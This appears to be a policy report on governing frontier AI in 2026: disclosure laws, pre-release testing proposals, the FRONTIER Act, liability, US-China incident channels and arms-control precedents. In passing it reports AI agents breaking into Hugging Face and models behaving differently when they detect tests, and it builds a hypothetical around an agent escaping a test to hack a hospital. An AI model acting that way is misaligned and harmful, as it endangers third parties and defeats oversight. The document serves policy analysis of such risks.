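American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for such reports, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, its main distinguishing feature according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. These laws make it easier to catch companies breaking their own rules but do little to stop them from writing weak ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that a power to block dangerous releases would go beyond current law.

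California has also considered who may act as an auditor. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. In October 2026, Crowell & Moring reported that new California laws had created a process for validating AI auditors. A register can expose unqualified auditors, but companies can still choose the most lenient qualified one.

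Federal testing remains voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release, and Anthropic already submits its systems to both CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review. The White House had postponed the signing over fears for American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

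Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on one company, Anthropic. The department's letter, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented, required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign has few other ways to comply. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June after reviewing the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

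The episode showed that the US government can cut off users' access to a model within a day. But export law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, and it is a poor way to judge whether a model is safe. It sets no published safety threshold for other developers to aim for, and it does nothing to stop American users from misusing a model or the developer from losing control of it.

China has the strictest control over public release. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard sets detailed tests. For example, developers must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a sample. Many of the questions concern political and social content, so a model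 could pass and still help an expert hacker. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. So China already has a regulator that can keep products off the market, but its tests were not designed mainly for the dangers that worry advocates of pacing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Both companies asked for binding federal rules in June 2026. They agreed on published safety frameworks, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers, penalties for breaking the rules, and no blanket immunity from lawsuits, but disagreed about who should decide on release.

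OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before release, once it has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants an outside auditor to check each large developer every year, and certified assessors to track how far AI has begun to improve itself.

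Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology. She argues that the test binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to run it. Suppose CAISI can evaluate one model at a time, each evaluation takes the full 30 days the law allows, and five developers submit models in the same week. CAISI finishes one, and the other four go on sale untested. If the developers had to wait instead, the last would wait five months.

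This choice also affects whether developers want CAISI to be well funded. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer loses nothing if the agency is short of staff, but if a slow agency delayed releases, developers would have a strong reason to lobby for its funding. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses the deadline, which seems a sensible compromise. She adds that a draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and that the main difficulty at that level would be hiring scarce experts, more than paying for computing.

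Even if an evaluation finished on time, a developer that disagreed with CAISI could publish its reasons and release the model anyway, and people could sue afterwards. Khan thinks this arrangement could work for most risks but not for catastrophes, which neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo.

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's proposal. The framework would require every covered developer to engage an independent evaluator, who could examine the company's best models, read its unredacted risk reports and publish a critical review. It would also give a government agency some way to block or deter releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The options it offers range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

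Anthropic also worries about governments abusing this power. One of its safeguards would let the agency act only if a company had failed to complete the required reports, if the evaluator was unsuitable or lacked time and access, or if the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk. The agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. But an evaluator who was too lenient could leave the agency unable to act against a dangerous model. Anthropic therefore suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common fund pay the evaluators.

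The two companies also disagree about state law. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to replace state rules on the same dangers. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. Khan warns that Congress can abolish state rules in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and certify assessors, and neither system would work in the meantime.

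Neither proposal would clearly have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The reporting duty in OpenAI's proposal covers incidents "involving deployed models", but the July attack involved an unreleased one. Anthropic's proposal covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and its other categories would only arguably cover the attack. SB 53 has the same injury requirement. Any definition that requires death or injury will miss the incidents that give the earliest warning.

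### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further than OpenAI's proposal. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, developers with the highest revenue and AI spending would have to retain a government-licensed evaluator, called an independent verification organisation. The evaluator could access unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

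The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. This would cover models still in training, which a ban on release would not. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and renewal would require a new finding of danger. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These limits are a large improvement on the June letter to Anthropic, which set no published conditions for ending the restriction.

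Still, the bill's ordinary safety standard is surprisingly permissive. The evaluator must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a high risk. The benefits might go mainly to the developer and its customers, while the risk falls on everyone. It is also odd to let a private evaluator decide how much danger a society should accept. Legislators could set that limit and leave the evaluator to estimate whether a model exceeds it.

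Penalties for ignoring an emergency order would reach $10 million per violation per day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so a daily fine of that size would take about 7% of its revenue. Wilful violations would also be crimes, which executives would take more seriously than a fine. For ordinary breaches, where the maximum is $1 million a day, Anthropic's proposal to scale fines with global revenue would work better against the largest developers.

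As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. One critic, in *Congress moves at tech pace*, pointed out that nothing tied this ban to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, perhaps as a violation of free speech, the ban on state rules could remain in force.

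On 19 November Trahan released a new outline under which state laws stronger than the bill would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI that improves itself. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Trahan may not need him to pass the bill in the House, but Trump could still veto it. If the bill does not pass before the old Congress ends in January, it will have to be reintroduced. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December, as Keith noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

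### Liability and the nuclear operators

Even if no law can reliably stop a dangerous model, the threat of paying for the damage may make a developer careful. In the United States, liability depends mostly on general state law, such as negligence and product liability. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person need not prove negligence. The directive compensates individuals, so it is less helpful to a business whose network an AI agent has damaged.

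OpenAI's proposal keeps companies accountable for severe harms but does not explain how. Khan lists what a statute would have to settle: how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether following the rules protects a company from liability or merely counts as evidence in its favour. If following the rules gave complete protection, a developer would have no financial reason to fix a danger that its evaluator had missed. Evaluators need incentives too, but an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have made them immune from claims over models they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Perhaps few firms would accept the work without some protection, but complete immunity would remove much of the financial risk of auditing carelessly.

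Liability also fails if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. The American nuclear industry addresses this with a shared fund, which can raise more than $10 billion. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator insures its own reactors, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator in the country has to contribute. This gives each operator a direct interest in the safety of the others. But the law limits what the operators owe, so the public would bear much of the cost of a very large disaster. A fund for AI would have only a handful of contributors, though they are much richer than most electricity companies.

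Insurance works alongside the industry's own inspections. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, US nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches how people work, checks the paperwork and rates the plant from 1 to 5. INPO shows the industry's chief executives which plants are doing badly, and the operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

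The plants did become more reliable. The typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO shares the credit with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, which also tightened its rules after the accident.

INPO's power depends heavily on the regulator behind it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. With the closed plant losing the company money, INPO took its complaints to the board, and the senior executives soon left.

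AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. In 1979 most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another without learning anything that would win customers. An OpenAI researcher inspecting Anthropic might learn how to build a better model. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but they have less experience of running the systems they inspect. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which makes staff more willing to admit mistakes but prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient. A similar body for AI could keep interviews and technical details private while sending its full findings to a regulator and publishing its ratings.

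### Delegation to Boeing

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Either government staff or licensed private evaluators could do the testing. The FAA has long used a mixture, delegating much of the work of checking a new aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, who know the design better than any official could. Flying became very safe under this system, but the system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

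Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. The final design relied on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface that controls the nose, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time. Key FAA officials did not learn of this change, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The sensor gave false readings on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

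A House committee concluded in 2020 that delegation had created conflicts of interest. Boeing paid the employees who acted for the FAA, and 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey reported undue pressure. Congress then gave the FAA a say in who acted for it and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. It kept delegation because the FAA could not have replaced all of Boeing's engineers.

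MCAS also shows the danger of approving a design that later changes. After an evaluator has tested a model, its developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it run for longer. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another test, and the FRONTIER Act would give the government 180 days to define what counts as a substantial modification. If the threshold is too high, a company could make a series of small changes, none of which requires a test, and end up with a very different model.

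Regulators with little expertise may not know what to ask. Khan notes that CAISI would develop its tests with the companies and rely on their measurements, so the companies could influence what counts as dangerous even if CAISI wrote the final standard. She suggests publishing the methods and having outsiders validate them. She also asks why the government does not test the models itself. The United States has only about five frontier developers, and a government team could use classified information and would not depend on a developer's fees. But the team would have to recruit from those developers, so it would need rules to keep staff from judging former employers or companies they hope to join.

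A government team is the better choice for tests on weapons and hacking, where secret intelligence matters most. Private evaluators can add independent views on how models behave and whether companies follow their procedures. Using both also makes it harder for a company or an administration to hide an unwelcome result.

### A public-private project

A government could take part in development itself instead of regulating private developers. Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly train the most advanced models. He expects this to be more secure, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than development by large technology companies or by one state. Access to advanced chips would give countries a reason to join. He combines the partnership with national regulation, an international inspection agency and controls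 on chips, and accepts that building these institutions may take years or decades.

A joint project would remove much of the competition among its members. If the companies shared the results, none would gain by cutting corners on safety to finish first. The project could also have state-level protection against theft, which Anthropic has said it would struggle to provide alone. But China would not be a member and might see an American-led project as the strongest evidence yet that it has to race. The project would make the race safer only if its members used their combined lead to slow down.

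A government that builds the technology it regulates also has a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics had complained for years that it put promotion ahead of safety. A government AI project would face the same pressure to put safety second whenever a minister had promised a result. Secrecy would make this worse, because the project could classify its incidents, making it hard for journalists, courts and outside researchers to find out about them. The project would need a separate inspectorate that reports to legislators instead of the project's managers.

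The most serious objection is the risk of a surprise seizure of power. Amodei fears that AI could make one possible, for instance if a government's automated army obeyed unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. Competition between companies at least makes it harder for one person to control every advanced model. An allied project could require several governments to approve each military or police use, and could run the models in more than one country. These safeguards would offer real protection only if the United States could not overrule its partners or shut them out, and Belfield's proposal has the United States in the lead.

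## Shared warnings and incident channels between governments

Governments that refuse to limit their own AI can still agree on what they fear, declare some uses off limits and warn each other about accidents. Rivals can take these steps early because they give up much less than they would by slowing down. The steps also affect the race, because each side has more reason to hold back if it believes the other sees the same danger.

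### Agreeing on the dangers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the closest thing to a common account of the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led more than 100 experts who summarised the research on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still accept its findings. Because it relies on public evidence, a Chinese negotiator could use it to point out that some models behave differently when they detect a test, without having to reveal anything about Chinese laboratories or take an American company's word for it.

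China was among about 30 countries and organisations that backed the report, but the United States, which had supported the previous edition, declined to. Bengio's panel published the report five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and described experts as divided over whether people might lose control of AI. The panel has published shorter updates between its annual editions, and one on the incidents of 2026 would give the two governments something more current to discuss.

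A *declared red line* is a public statement that a state will not do a certain thing or will not tolerate it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries had taken this position together, and it probably required little compromise, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. They did not specify how much control a human must have, so the wording would allow an AI system to recommend a launch and an officer to have only five minutes to approve it. They also provided no way to verify compliance.

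Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 than the Lima statement, which both governments had published. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's defences that shoot down missiles automatically would break the first commitment but perhaps not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the understanding in a written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it.

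### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first round in September alongside trade talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal from these talks for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

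Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account of the agreement. In the White House's version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The next exchange would be held "by November 2026", and the two countries would also set up a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), has the same content but uses the terms "China-US AI dialogue" and "AI-related incidents".

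Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. He claimed that Xi liked the new term too, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in wording is harmless as long as American officials use "super intelligence" to mean all AI. But an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could interpret the term strictly and claim that the channel does not cover ordinary AI agents.

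Neither version gives a starting date for the channel, defines an incident or specifies what information a warning should contain. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

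Whether the promised November exchange took place depends partly on which meeting was meant. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump and Xi discussed AI. But UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report written beforehand, gave 27 November as the date of the next official round. No public account of that round seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether officials met or settled any of these details.

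### The hotline, the navies and the reactors

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum agreeing to maintain a direct telegraph link and deliver messages promptly to their leaders. They chose text over voice, which gave each side time to translate and think.

The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate, so that the Soviets would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. But leaders could also send false messages over it. When Jimmy Carter used the line in 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had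 invited the troops, an explanation Carter publicly called false.

China has also used military channels to show displeasure, so they are least reliable when relations are worst. It suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the suspended channel but have made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Military officials from both countries met in early November 2026 to work on a separate memorandum about crisis communication. If it leads to another channel, the two governments will have to decide which one to use for an accident with military AI.

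The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement also regulated how the American and Soviet navies behaved. Their warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. It banned mock attacks on each other's ships, required crews to signal their manoeuvres and had the navies exchange information about collisions. Officers met every year to review incidents, usually in private, which let them discuss a captain's mistakes without defending them in public.

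The agreement set no minimum distance between ships and did not cover submerged submarines. In 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Four years later, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters from which the Soviet Union claimed the right to exclude them. Even so, serious incidents became less common, and the yearly meetings continued even when relations were very bad. Engineers from both countries could review AI incidents at similar meetings.

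Chernobyl is the nearest precedent for an AI accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced it only on the evening of the 28th, after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention requires the state responsible for a release of radioactive material to notify countries that may be affected "forthwith" if the release could cross a border and threaten safety there. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply details such as the probable cause and the weather. Each member must also name a contact point and promptly answer requests for more information.

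The convention has no penalties, and the state where the accident happened judges whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility and no country sent a notification. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could have argued that it had no duty to report.

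### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking ability, and a configuration error leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent gets into the patient records of a hospital in Chengdu, China. The hospital's technicians notice an unfamiliar account copying files and shut the system down. Doctors have to work on paper, and ambulances take some patients to other hospitals.

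**Detection.** The hospital has to report a serious intrusion to the Chinese authorities within hours, so by Monday afternoon Beijing knows about the attack but not who is behind it. The traffic comes from rented servers in a third country. Chinese investigators may suspect criminals or American intelligence, but they have little reason to suspect a failed experiment.

**The company's report.** The company is slow to notice the problem, as OpenAI was after the attack on Hugging Face. On Thursday an engineer reads the test's logs and the company stops the agent. It may have no duty to tell the government. California's reporting law would probably not apply unless a patient was hurt, and a report under it would go to state officials, not to the Treasury, which leads the talks with China. The company's lawyers may also advise it to say nothing, because the hospital could use an admission in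 court.

If the company does tell Washington, the government needs a team that can read the logs and has the authority to demand them, so that it can establish what happened and whether the agent left behind copies of itself or stolen passwords. Without a domestic duty to report, Washington may first hear of the accident in an angry message from Beijing.

Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to warn China. If the test is a threat to national security, as in the September proposal, an incident at one hospital may not qualify. If every unauthorised connection counts, warnings could become so frequent that officials stop reading them closely. A more useful rule would require a warning whenever an agent enters a foreign system on which lives depend, or whenever its developer cannot confirm that it has stopped. A deadline would also help. The International Atomic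 Energy Agency, which runs the nuclear notification system, asks countries to report within 24 hours any event rated level 2 or higher on its seven-level severity scale.

A warning modeled on the 1986 convention could be short. It would state when the intrusion happened, which addresses the agent used, which systems it is known to have entered and whether it is still running, and it would name an engineer who can answer questions at any hour. The hospital can then search for anything the agent left behind, without needing the model's weights or an explanation of how the company trained it.

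In its reply, Beijing confirms that it has received the warning and reports whether the intrusion has stopped. It could also agree not to retaliate while the two sides compare logs. If it doesn't answer, Washington cannot tell whether the message reached anyone with the power to call off a response.

In this case, the victim's government knew about the intrusion three days before the company that caused it did. A channel used only for warnings from the country responsible would have carried nothing during those days. The two governments should therefore also be able to send each other inquiries, such as "Is any company in your country testing an agent that uses these addresses?", with a deadline for the answer. But the US government can answer truthfully only if it can get this information from American developers. The same is true for the Chinese government if the agent is Chinese and the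 hospital American.

### What each side would hide

The most useful part of a warning may also be the most dangerous to share. If the agent entered through an unknown flaw in common software, the hospital needs to know about the flaw to repair it. But Chinese hackers could then use the flaw against anyone who runs the same software, and American intelligence might have been relying on it. One remedy is to tell the software's maker first and send Beijing the details once a repair is ready, but this would leave the hospital exposed for longer.

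Washington would also reveal what an unreleased American model can do and how poorly its developer controlled it. Beijing's reply could expose weaknesses in China's hospital networks and show how quickly its investigators spot an intruder. These worries are reasonable. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials recommend the talks because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who reads this has a good reason to disclose as little as possible.

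Beijing also has to decide whether to believe the warning. A government could hack a hospital on purpose and blame a runaway agent, so an apology alone proves little. The company's logs would be better evidence, especially if they matched the hospital's own records. Regular exchanges of such evidence would make false explanations riskier, because a forged log would have to fit what the other side already knew.

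### Whether relations can bear more

Warnings are probably close to the limit of what the United States and China can agree on. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and said of that competition, "We must stay ahead." Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the summit's pledges as symbolic and the two countries as leaders of hardening technology blocs. Washington's Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains, has 26 signatories, and 37 countries have joined the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July.

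Beijing also wants a different kind of agreement. When a journalist suggested that the September arrangement reflected America's narrow focus on safety and alerts, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that the United Nations should be the main forum, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Trump rejects global regulation, but after Shenzhen he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

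All this makes an early treaty limiting AI unlikely, but it does not explain why the channel is so vague. China and the United States both belong to the 1986 nuclear convention, so they already accept contact points, rules on what information to share and a duty to answer questions about nuclear accidents. Applying the same rules to AI accidents would be harder, because an intrusion is easier to hide than a radioactive cloud and a warning can reveal more. Still, naming a contact point and testing the line every week would reveal almost nothing. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and could agree there on a contact point and a deadline for replies without much weakening either side's position in the race.

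## Lessons from arms control between rival states

Rival states find it much harder to limit a weapon than to warn each other about accidents. This is odd, because two rivals that kept the same balance of power with fewer weapons would both be better off. Military spending took up about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difficulty to inspections.

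### The trouble with inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare because inspections that expose cheating can also make the inspected state easier to attack. Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements are rare, since a state that promised to disarm could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. But someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspections therefore have to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or build up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the *transparency–security trade-off*.

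Their model includes a formula for how good detection has to be. Suppose that a state which starts arming in secret succeeds within a given period with probability λ, and that its rival detects an unfinished attempt with probability τ. Let *k* be the cost of the attempt, *G* what success is worth compared with punishment, and *S* the largest reward that the rival can afford to offer for compliance. If the state cares about the future almost as much as the present, it will keep the agreement when

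[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With a reward of 10, a gain of 40, a cost of 1 and a 10% chance of success, the rival has to detect at least 22% of attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, it has to detect 63%. If the state cannot safely allow inspections that would catch more than half of attempts, an agreement is possible at a 10% chance of success but not at 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a weapon that a state can build quickly is harder to limit.

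The trade-off helps to explain Iraq's behaviour after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for the usual explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. If they are right, a government that refused to open its data centres would not necessarily be breaking an AI agreement.

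### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed largely over who would take the first risk. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every mine and factory that could contribute to a bomb, and inspect all other nuclear work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which then had the world's only nuclear weapons, would dispose of them once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards.

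In the 1946 talks on controlling atomic weapons, the American plan would have required Soviet scientists to stop work while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union, a closed country, would also have had to admit foreign inspectors, knowing that American aircraft might one day attack it. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its lead before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Perhaps neither government wanted an agreement badly enough for any sequence to work, but small simultaneous steps would at least have divided the risk. If the United States offered to pause AI development only after China had opened its data centres, Beijing could object, as the Soviet Union did, to being inspected before its rival had given anything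 up.

### Weapons that outsiders could count

In 1922, five countries agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, and it stopped most new construction for ten years. Britain and the United States avoided an expensive building race. Japan had to accept a smaller fleet, but in return Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

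The treaty had no inspectors and did not need them, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. Shipyards could hide a small excess in tonnage, but governments thought this hardly mattered.

The same powers could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it did not want France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, to find out. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Like an aircraft factory, and unlike a battleship, a data centre can serve civilian or military purposes, so limits on data centres would also require inspectors.

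The naval limits held for more than a decade, but countries competed instead in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan resented its smaller share and announced in 1934 that it would leave. The treaty expired at the end of 1936.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but by 1972 satellites let them count each other's missile silos and watch submarines under construction. That year, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, each agreed to defend no more than two areas against missiles, a limit they later lowered to one. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

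*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) uses the ABM Treaty to show that a government can pursue disarmament, stability and its own advantage through a single agreement. Because the treaty left both countries with few missile defences, neither could expect to survive retaliation if it struck first, and neither needed more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Each also gained an advantage. The freeze on launchers suited Washington because the Soviet Union was still adding them in 1972 and the United States was not. Moscow restrained an American defence programme that it feared it could not match.

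The SALT I freeze limited American and Soviet missile launchers but not warheads, so both arsenals kept growing as the two countries put several warheads on each missile. An AI agreement that limited only chips could fail in the same way if developers found algorithms that achieved more with each chip. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Verification had worked, but the treaty allowed either country to leave with six months' notice, which the United States gave.

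### Inspectors who saw only what they needed

Satellites could not reliably track smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night, so the superpowers needed inspectors to verify a ban on them. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. From 1986 they worked on a narrower plan. Inspectors would watch one production site, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

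The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. The Soviet Union gave up more weapons, but in return the United States removed missiles from West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

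Better inspections were probably not the only reason for this success. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucracy and incompetence. According to New Books Network's description of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by domestic political changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. American officials also objected that the ban did not apply to China, which had built many such missiles.

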